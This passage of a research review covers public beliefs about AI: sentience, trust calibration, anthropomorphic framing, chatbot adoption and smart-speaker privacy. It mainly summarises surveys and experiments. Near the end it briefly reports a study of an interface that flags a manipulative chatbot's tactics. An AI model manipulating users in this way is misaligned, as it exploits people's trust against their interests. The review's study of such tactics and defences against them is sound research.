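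Lemoine could also have convinced some readers while the experts' ridicule put others off, so that the two effects cancelled out. Incidents may also change which AI people think is sentient more than how many people think one is. In 2023, 20% of Americans thought some AI was sentient but only 10% thought ChatGPT was, according to the Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*. Some of those who thought an AI was sentient, but not ChatGPT, may have been thinking of LaMDA or Bing.

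People also come to the belief through personal experience. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. Behaviour such as a gradual change of tone or an unexpected question seemed to persuade them more than statements of empathy did. This figure doesn't contradict the much lower AIMS figures, because it would include anyone who held the belief for only one evening. Shevlin argues that companies have encouraged such reactions by designing chatbots to seem human. On that view, Lemoine was an early example of something that would have happened to many users anyway.

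Concern about harm did rise. Anthis and colleagues asked Americans whether robots and AIs may be harmful to different groups of people:

| AI may be harmful to | Late 2021 | Spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

The survey can't separate the effects of LaMDA, ChatGPT, Sydney and the March 2023 open letter in which prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, because all four came between its two waves. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the language of warning tripled as a share of the language around AI, and that much of the new coverage of danger was about fraud and abuse. Concern about personal harm rose most, which would fit a fear of fraud. Repeated warnings therefore seem a more likely cause of the rise than one strange conversation with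 Bing, though the timing alone can't prove it.

In this survey, ratings of AI's thinking and feelings rose slightly, but ratings of how far the average computer has "a mind of its own" did not change significantly. The Sentience Institute nevertheless announced that "people increasingly view AIs as having minds of their own". Headlines can leave out the details of a careful survey, as they did with the Facebook experiment.

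Neither AIMS nor the study of news coverage measured opinion immediately before and after a single incident. A daily survey already running when a story broke could do this by comparing people who answered just before with those who answered just after. It would need a large sample, because with 500 people in each group and about 18% believing in sentient AI, the margin of error on the change would be nearly five percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 2,800 people in each group. Researchers would also have to survey people again months later to see whether the effect lasted.

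Search data are easier to get but are weaker evidence of belief. Ryazanov and colleagues show that Google searches for AI surged right after ChatGPT's launch, which is good evidence of interest. A similar surge after Lemoine's interview would not show what people concluded, because someone who searches for "Is LaMDA sentient?" may be a believer, a sceptic or a student writing an essay.

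## Experiments that link beliefs about AI to trust

Interviews and surveys can show that people who hold a certain belief about a chatbot also trust it more, but the trust may have come first. In an experiment, researchers can change what people believe, or how the chatbot behaves, and see whether trust changes. They can also try to correct trust directly by changing what appears alongside an answer.

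### How researchers measure calibrated trust

Researchers measure how well people's trust is calibrated by counting two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) and rejecting a right one (under-reliance).

Suppose Rosa and Omar ask an assistant the same 100 questions, and it gets 80 right. Rosa accepts 90 of its answers and Omar accepts 70.

| | Rosa | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she or he accepts | 76 | 66 |
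| Right answers she or he wrongly rejects | 4 of 80 (5%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) |
| Wrong answers she or he wrongly accepts | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Wrong answers she or he rejects | 6 | 16 |
| Right calls in total | 82 | 82 |

Rosa and Omar each make the right call 82 times, only two more than someone who accepts everything. Omar is much better at spotting wrong answers, but the assistant gives only 20 of them, and he loses most of his advantage by rejecting 14 right ones. One kind of mistake may also matter more than the other. If the questions are about drug doses, Omar's extra rejections lead to some calls to a pharmacist, while any of Rosa's 14 wrong acceptances could make her ill. If they are practising for a pub quiz, accepting most answers, as Rosa does, is fine and saves time.

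Counting accepted answers treats a grudging yes the same as a confident one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, instead asked people how likely each answer was to be right, and calculated two scores. The first is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into groups by the confidence people gave, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

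E = sum over groups of (n ÷ N) × |average confidence − share right|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose Lena is 95% confident in 60 of the assistant's answers and 60% confident in the other 40, and the assistant is right on 80% of each group. Her average confidence is 81%, close to the assistant's 80% accuracy, but her error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17. She could reduce it to zero by saying "80%" every time, but she still wouldn't know which answers to reject.

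The second score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If we treat accepting an answer as high confidence and rejecting it as low, and count tied pairs as half, Rosa scores about 0.63 and Omar 0.81.

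In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 Americans judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o after reading the model's explanation. Their judgments had an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, slightly worse than Rosa's. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

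On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. But the researchers had picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers would naturally have expected more, and they may well overestimate accuracy less in everyday use. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't depend directly on how many answers are right.

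### Intelligence, feelings and advice

In a 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues, the 410 Americans who rated ChatGPT's consciousness also did an advice task. Each answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could switch to it. The choices actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate the advice was. The advice conflicted with the participant's own answer on 39% of questions, and participants switched on 58% of those.

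People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, while those who credited it with more experience of feelings such as happiness or guilt switched somewhat less often. The link with experience is much less clear. The 95% confidence interval for its coefficient ran from −2.04 to −0.04, which barely excluded zero. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, supported the link more strongly.

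Ratings of consciousness itself had a correlation of −0.10 with taking advice, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship. But the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no relationship than if there was a positive one. This counts against the worry that people who think a chatbot is conscious will follow whatever it says, at least when the advice is about geography. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and that a capacity for feelings might matter more when the advice is about a relationship or mental health.

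All these links are correlational, because the researchers measured people's beliefs about ChatGPT's mind and did not try to change them. They randomised only whether people did the advice task or the ratings first. Someone who already trusts ChatGPT might both take its advice and rate it as clever. People who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so differences between these users and other people may explain part of the negative link with experience.

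The study also measured how much participants relied on the advice without showing whether their reliance matched its accuracy. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, and participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing it and 63.1% after, so switching made almost no difference to their accuracy. Participants who happened to receive more accurate advice did not follow it noticeably more often, and participants were about as willing to switch in the second half of the task as in the first.

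People's stated trust did not always match their behavior. Those who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't switch more often. Survey answers about trust alone would have suggested that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people rely on it.

An experiment on chatbots' behaviour found a similar difference between how cleverness and human qualities affect trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. Each of 58 people talked to all nine combinations. Moving from low to medium competence raised trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, while the same step in warmth raised it by only half a point. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but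 competence had no detectable effect on how human it seemed.

Another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in empathy. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it was better at recognising how they felt. When it appeared to share their feelings, they found it more human but did not trust it more. This supports the pattern in the advice task. Because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour, it must have caused the differences. But they did not change beliefs separately from behaviour, and a chatbot instructed to be less capable and coherent deserves less trust whatever people believe about it. Participants were also young, with an average age of 21, and the study measured only self-reported trust.

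*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested a humanlike chatbot style on 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, chatted informally and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but trust did not consistently rise, either in survey answers or in a game played for money. The same design could increase trust in one country and reduce it in another.

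The humanlike style had no significant effect on how intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed. If people base their trust mainly on competence, that would explain why trust did not rise overall, but not why countries differed.

Users also seem to mean something fairly modest by "humanlike." In an earlier experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% placed the chatbot on the "conscious" side of a five-point scale. But when people explained in their own words what made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. As with eavesdropping, far more people accepted the idea when a researcher suggested it than brought it up themselves.

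### Early experiments with metaphors and motives

Before ChatGPT, researchers had shown that a short description could change how people judged a chatbot. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told people that a travel-booking bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A control group got no description. In place of a real bot, hired customer-support workers typed the replies without knowing which description the participant had read.

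The researchers report 260 participants, though their analysis of the first experiment covers 140. All scores in the table are out of 5.

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Ease of use, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People expected less of the bots described as a "toddler" or a "teenager", then liked them more. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. In another experiment, people were more interested in trying a bot whose description made it sound competent and warm. A company that advertises a brilliant assistant could therefore attract customers and then lose them when the assistant turns out to be ordinary.

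This seems to conflict with the finding that people take more advice from a chatbot they consider intelligent. But Khadpe and colleagues changed people's expectations before they used the bot, while Colombatto and colleagues asked about a product many participants already knew. Someone who expects a bot to perform like a toddler and finds that it performs like a skilled travel agent will probably end up with a high opinion of the bot's abilities. The result also depends on the bot performing well. If the hidden workers had made a toddler's mistakes, the description might have seemed accurate and put people off.

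Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) changed people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. Beforehand, some participants read that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to deceive them. Of those told that it cared, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and 44% of those told it would try to deceive them.

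The descriptions affected what people thought of the advice, although all three groups used the same chatbots. People in the caring group rated theirs as more effective. They also wrote to it more warmly and got warmer replies, so the conversation seemed to confirm what they had read. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, and half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules. The descriptions had more effect with GPT-3, which could adapt its replies more.

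The low figure for the manipulative description suggests that people don't automatically believe what a researcher tells them about an AI. Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the warning may have prompted people to form their own opinion. They then had half an hour of presumably ordinary conversation with the chatbot, which gave them a chance to see that it wasn't deceiving them.

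### Videos about machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested three common ways of talking about language models, using videos under five minutes long that shared a narrator, an introduction and a basic account of how models learn from data. The machine video explained how a model generates text, the tool video covered what people can use it for, and the companion video presented it as a possible social partner with intentions. These approaches follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by its mechanism, by its purpose, or by beliefs and goals.

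In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for two of the three kinds of capacity:

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
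| Emotional, such as having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Even after the companion video, participants rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale on average, so the video made people less dismissive without convincing most of them that models have feelings. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. But the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so people were not merely repeating what they had heard.

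People who attributed more of a mind to language models did not trust their answers more. Those who watched the companion video rated their trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who watched the tool video. The other two groups' ratings fell in between. A company that wants people to trust its chatbot's facts might therefore do better to present it as a tool.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people to see whether the videos affected reliance. They adapted a task that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had designed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. For each of eight factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious model called Theta, then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of its explanations, split evenly between right and wrong answers, contradicted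 themselves. For example, one explanation included both the claim that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the claim that diving was completely banned in the area.

The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos barely affected overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video.

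The machine video did affect how people handled contradictions. Across all groups, people agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its contradictory ones, compared with 87% and 57% in the machine group. Knowing how a model generates text may make people more alert to its contradictions. But the difference is only a few points, and other researchers should repeat the test before anyone bases a public campaign on it.

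This extra caution could not have improved people's scores much, because Chen and colleagues had made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers. It would probably help in ordinary use. When Kim and colleagues had language models explain 12 right and 12 wrong answers, three explanations contradicted themselves, all of them for wrong answers.

Using Theta, an unreliable product, for a few minutes also weakened the companion video's effect. People who had watched the video rated language models' thinking capacities at 5.41 on average if they did the questions first, compared with 5.83 if they did the ratings first.

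### Human wording and frightening content

Critics of language that describes AI in human terms often assume that it changes readers' opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most read seven or eight pages from news articles and other texts about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. The researchers edited each text into two versions with the same content. In one passage, for example, what nobody fully understands is either "how they think and make the decisions they do" or "the mechanisms behind them", depending on the version.

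Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible for harm from AI, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured wording having no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

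Reading that AI "thinks" did not make people shift responsibility from the developer to the AI, but Shi and colleagues may still be right that people's theories of a chatbot shape whom they blame.

Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Their views on job replacement and on the responsibility of users and developers did not seem to change. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

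The evidence is stronger for the change in views on AI's effect on society than for the change in views on safety testing. The researchers asked the same question about AI's effect on society before and after people read the article, so the article is the most likely cause of that change. The safety testing questions differed, which could account for part of the change in answers. The researchers also compared this group's answers before and after reading, without a matching group that read something else. The study did not follow people over time, so the effects may have worn off the next day.

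Chen and colleagues found that a short video could change beliefs about AI, while Hou and colleagues found that describing AI in human terms hardly did. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different outcomes. Chen and colleagues asked whether language models have intentions, memories and feelings, and Hou and colleagues asked about jobs, blame and safety. Hou and colleagues' texts could have made readers slightly more inclined to see a mind in AI without affecting those answers, just as the companion video changed ratings of AI's mind without changing overall reliance.

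The strength of the message differed too. Hou and colleagues' participants probably spent longer reading than Chen and colleagues' spent watching, but most of what they read was identical in both versions. The companion video had a whole section arguing for one view of language models. The articles on danger also argued directly, and they did change opinions. By 2026, most Americans had already seen many phrases such as "AI thinks", so a few pages with or without them would change their total exposure very little.

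The medium is another possible reason, since a narrated video with animations may hold people's attention better than several pages of text. Nobody has separated these explanations. Researchers could do so by presenting both the companion message and the human wording in video and article form, and asking everyone about AI's mind as well as about blame and jobs. They would need to repeat the messages over several months to learn whether small effects add up.

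### Explanations, links and signs of doubt

Another approach is to change what the chatbot shows people, without trying to change their theories. Kim and colleagues gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, along with answers from the chatbot Theta, half of which were right. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. The first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with Theta. The others show the share of questions people would answer correctly if Theta were right on 50% or 80% of them and people kept agreeing at the same rates.

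| What Theta showed | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct if Theta is 50% right | Correct if Theta is 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an assistant's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as calibrated trust requires. Sources alone work best when the assistant is wrong half the time. Adding an explanation to the sources would work best with a more accurate assistant, because people would then reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones.

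All four figures in the last column are below the 80% that someone would get by accepting every answer Theta gave. People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is probably because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people in a pilot study answered correctly, so people's own hunches tended to be wrong. They would presumably do better on subjects they know something about.

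Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so opening the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and relevant. A chatbot that shows made-up or irrelevant links could gain the same credibility without giving readers any way to correct its mistakes.

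Contradictions also helped people spot errors. People agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation and 69.7% of those with a contradictory one. One contradictory response included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Kim and colleagues had not planned these contradictions, so the questions could have caused the difference, but Chen and colleagues later inserted contradictions deliberately and got a similar result. People in both experiments still accepted most contradictory answers.

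In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations from a model that were worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were less confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more doubt. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

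The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, and no participant used a chatbot that adjusted its wording to each answer.

Matching the model's wording to its confidence improved calibration but did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A warning that an answer may be wrong is much more useful to someone who can check it elsewhere, as the tenant with a question about her rent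 could on the housing agency's website.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface meant to lower trust in a manipulative chatbot by pointing out the manipulative tactics in its messages. The interface lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations and of its good intentions by 0.84, but lowered their intention to rely on its advice by only 0.52. Even after everyone learned the chatbot's true incentive, people who had seen the warnings rated its advice lower than those who had not, so the interface had some effect beyond exposing the motive. The reliance figure measures intentions, which may differ from behavior.

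## What beliefs do to adoption and everyday use

Experiments can't show whether a belief keeps people away from a product, because participants have already agreed to use it. Fear alone often doesn't keep people away. Most British smartphone owners in YouGov's poll thought their phone probably listened to them unprompted. But a smart speaker is easier to do without than a phone, as one non-user in Lau and colleagues' study pointed out. Beliefs should therefore matter most for products that people can easily refuse, such as speakers and chatbots.

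Smart speakers became more common despite people's fears. About 8% of Americans had one in 2017, according to a poll cited in *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?*, a study of attitudes to voice assistants. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), put the share at 35% in February 2026. The Portland recording and the news that company staff listened to customers both came between those dates. Fear may still have slowed sales; nobody knows how many people would have bought a speaker without it.

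### More use, but no more trust

Chatbot use has also grown. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 49% said they used a chatbot, up from 33% in August 2024. The real increase may be larger than 16 percentage points because Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, so someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up should have said yes. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, and the same person would probably say no. Fewer adults, 34%, use a chatbot at least several times a week.

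Americans' trust in AI did not rise as more of them used it. In April 2025, 75% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026, 76% thought so (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), although the share who had used AI to research a topic had grown from 37% to 51%.

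Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". But a person can sensibly use a chatbot she trusts only some of the time, for instance to draft a letter or get an answer she can check. The question about trust also covers everything AI generates, so some people may have been thinking of fake videos.

People who use AI more do trust it more, as the 2025 poll found:

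| Use of AI tools | Trust it most or almost all of the time | Only some of the time | Hardly ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 43% | 48% | 7% |
| Sometimes | 23% | 61% | 13% |
| Rarely | 21% | 55% | 22% |
| Never | 11% | 42% | 42% |

Either trust leads people to use AI, or using it builds trust. The flat trend in trust doesn't rule out the second explanation. If 14% of adults went from using AI rarely to using it very often, and their trust rose by the 22-point gap between those groups, the share of all adults who trust AI most of the time would grow by only about three points. Polls of this size can't reliably detect a change that small.

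### Why one poll finds 49% and another 65%

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report an Elon University survey in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. That figure should be lower than Pew's 49%, since everyone who used one in the past week also counts as a user. Elon polled 1,505 people in May 2026, three months after Pew, but growth at the rate Pew found would explain only about three points of the difference.

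The figures for individual chatbots show where the polls differ:

| Chatbot | Pew: ever use | Elon: used in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 43% |
| Gemini | 24% | 38% |
| Copilot | 17% | 19% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 13% |
| Claude | 6% | 9% |
| Grok | 8% | 7% |

Most of the gap comes from Gemini. Google has built its AI into phones and its search engine, and some of Elon's respondents may have counted that as using Gemini. Pew asked separately about AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of adults read. Someone who reads them every day could reasonably tell Pew that she doesn't use a chatbot and tell Elon that she has used Gemini.

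The samples also differ. Language model users made up 77% of the people Elon surveyed, so its 65% figure depends on how well the weighting corrected for this.

Rainie and Anderson describe the 65% as a rise from 52% in early 2025, but the two figures measure different things. The 52%, from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), is the share who "ever use" a language model. Only 27% of adults used one at least several times a week. If both polls were accurate, weekly use must have grown by more than 13 points.

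Broader questions produce even higher figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans how often they "use or interact with" AI, and 79% had done so in the past month. Annenberg asked mostly the same people twice, and the share who had not used AI rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July. Some students and teachers may have stopped for the summer, or people may have changed their minds about what counts as interacting with AI. Either way, the change is a reason not to assume that use only goes up.

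### Worry and ownership of voice assistants

*Understanding the Role of Privacy and Trust in Intelligent Personal Assistant Adoption* (Liao, Vitak and colleagues, 2019) compared users and non-users of voice assistants through a January 2018 survey of 1,160 staff at two American universities, nearly all of them graduates. One scale from 1 to 5 measured worry, with statements such as "I am concerned that the device is always listening". Another, with the same range, measured confidence that companies keep the data secure and leave the microphones off until someone uses the device.

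Among otherwise similar people, each extra point of worry multiplied the odds of owning a smart speaker by 0.61. The odds are the chance of owning one divided by the chance of not owning one. For someone with a 29% chance, the average in this survey, an extra point of worry would lower it to 20%. An extra point of confidence multiplied the odds by 1.31, which would raise a 29% chance to 35%.

Worry about assistants had no clear link with using one on a phone, perhaps because phones come with an assistant installed. Smart speaker owners were more worried than non-owners about the data that phone apps collect, so they can't simply be people who don't care about privacy.

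Liao and colleagues point out that a single survey can't establish causes. Worry may stop people from buying a speaker, but living with one may also reduce the worry, either because nothing bad happens or because owners want to feel they made a good choice. Someone's opinion of Amazon could affect both how much they worry and whether they buy.

The 816 people without a speaker provide slightly better evidence of whether beliefs affect adoption, because owning one can't have eased their worries. About 52% were sure they would not buy one, 41% thought they might, and 6.5% expected to within a year. Those with more confidence in the companies were more open to buying, which suggests that beliefs matter before anyone owns the device. But people were only reporting what they would do, and someone who has no use for a speaker can easily agree that it is risky. Whether people already used an assistant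 on their phone made a much bigger difference than a point on either scale.

Owners who received their speaker as a gift could provide a better test. They made up 47% of owners, and their own level of worry did not lead to the purchase. If they were as relaxed as owners who had bought one, that would suggest that owning a speaker reduces worry. The test would be imperfect, because few people give a smart speaker to a friend who hates the idea of having one.

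*Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* reports focus groups with 65 people from the same survey. Users and non-users were about equally worried about privacy in general, but users were less worried about assistants, scoring 2.75 out of 5 compared with 3.32 for non-users. This could be because people adjust their view of a product once they have it, or because they choose products they already feel comfortable with.

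A frightening belief about how AI assistants work can even make refusing to use them seem pointless. One participant, Charlotte, said that "they are listening to our every peep and move" and that she didn't know how to prevent it. Many participants were similarly resigned and felt they might as well enjoy the convenience.

### When AI seems magical

Some folk theories draw people to AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who understand AI less are typically more willing to use it. Four surveys had shown that people expect the opposite. People's views of how capable, ethical or dangerous AI is did not explain the link. Tully and colleagues attribute it to a sense that AI is magical, which people who understand AI less are more likely to feel.

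If people who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it, teaching them how a chatbot works could make them use it less. That need not be bad, since some people may be using it for things it does poorly. But it would give companies a commercial reason not to explain how their chatbots work. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) asks marketers where to draw the line between creating excitement and misleading customers.

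*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalyses one of the six studies and reaches a narrower conclusion. People with lower AI literacy were more likely to have tried several of the less common kinds of AI tool, which is different from being keener on AI in general. A combined score can hide this difference. Suppose people rate their use of five tools from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Maya uses a chatbot constantly and nothing else, so she averages 1.8. Ben has tried all five once or twice and rates each one 2, so he averages 2.0 and looks more receptive, although Maya uses AI far more. The reanalysis covers only one study, so the other five may still support the broader claim.

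In Quinnipiac's polls, people who felt they knew more about AI were more likely to use it and be excited about it. In 2025, 61% of people who felt they knew hardly anything about AI never used it, compared with 18% of those who felt they knew a great deal. In 2026, 12% of the first group and 44% of the second were excited about AI. But people can feel knowledgeable without understanding how AI works, and those who use a chatbot every day will naturally feel they know more about it.

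The best test would be to teach some people how AI works and track how much they use it over the following months. The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a short video about how language models generate text barely changed how much people relied on a model's answers overall. But a few minutes of video may not be enough to remove a sense of magic, and people in an experiment can't decide to stop using the product.

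### Precautions and self-censorship

Many people accept a product but limit how they use it. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 11% had disabled the assistant on their phone and another 11% had stopped using it. When 425 people who didn't use a phone assistant gave their main reason in their own words, most saw little use for it or found it more trouble than doing the task themselves. Only 28 (7%) mentioned privacy or trust.

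Muting and unplugging the speaker are clearer signs of concern. Lau and colleagues found them rare among Michigan owners, but Alorini and colleagues found them common among Saudi users. People can also watch what they say, and some focus-group participants kept certain topics for more private places. One of them, James, said there was nothing he would share "that Alexa would hear that would embarrass me". Someone who already watches his words near the speaker may honestly report no privacy concerns.

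People who censor themselves with chatbots leave things out, which is hard for a survey to detect. Polls usually ask about topics instead. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 50% of Americans would not consider asking AI for advice on a personal matter, while 60% had used it to look up an answer. This difference may reflect many people's preference for doing some things themselves, and not only caution about private information, since 52% would not consider having AI write an email to someone.

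Many people ask chatbots for medical advice, even though people tend to regard health as private and 71% of Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of chatbot users had asked for such advice, more than the 27% who used chatbots for news. People seeking medical advice may leave out their name or pretend to ask for a friend. Researchers could test this by giving people the same medical problem to discuss, telling only half of them that the company stores the conversation, and counting the details each group reveals.

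People also protect themselves against wrong answers. In Elon's 2026 survey, 66% of users said they check answers against sources other than language models, and 51% had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly. These self-reports probably overstate how often people check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants never opened a source. But they had nothing at stake, and someone who checks medical answers but not trivia could truthfully say that she checks.

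### Why half of Americans don't use chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, asked the 51% of adults who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons:

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust the answers to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
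| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Others would judge them | 3% | 11% |

More than half of non-users chose privacy as a major reason, compared with 7% who named it unprompted as their main reason for not using a phone assistant. The surveys covered different products and samples, but they also asked different questions. Pew let people choose as many of its listed reasons as they wanted, and, as in the eavesdropping surveys, more people accept an explanation than suggest it themselves.

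Privacy concerns are also just as common among people who use AI. Annenberg asked Americans what effect they thought AI would have over the next ten years, and grouped the answers by how often people used it:

| Expectation | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| *Very* bad for privacy and data security | 51% | 46% | 39% |
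| Good for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |

Non-users are more likely than users to expect severe harm to privacy, so fear may keep some of them away. But users and non-users differ much more in the benefits they expect. Differences by age also suggest that fear is not the main barrier to use. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, according to Gottfried and colleagues, yet 66% of them use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over.

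False theories about chatbots probably keep well below a fifth of adults from using them, according to a rough estimate from the Pew figures. About 40% of non-users, or 20% of all adults, did not call lack of interest a major reason, and they are the people most likely to start if their other objections disappeared. Only 16% of non-users, or 8% of adults, said that lack of interest played no part at all. Many people in both groups have well-founded objections, since chatbots do make errors and companies do store conversations. Others just don't know how to start.

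This estimate would be too low if the lack of interest comes from a folk theory. Someone who thinks a chatbot is "just autocomplete" or a more polite search engine has little reason to try one, and would tell Pew that she isn't interested. Liao and colleagues' respondents who saw no benefit in a phone assistant may have tried it and been right, but a person who has never used a chatbot is guessing. Pew's list can't separate a considered lack of interest from a low opinion of what the product can do. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking non-users what they think would happen if they typed in a question they needed answered that week.

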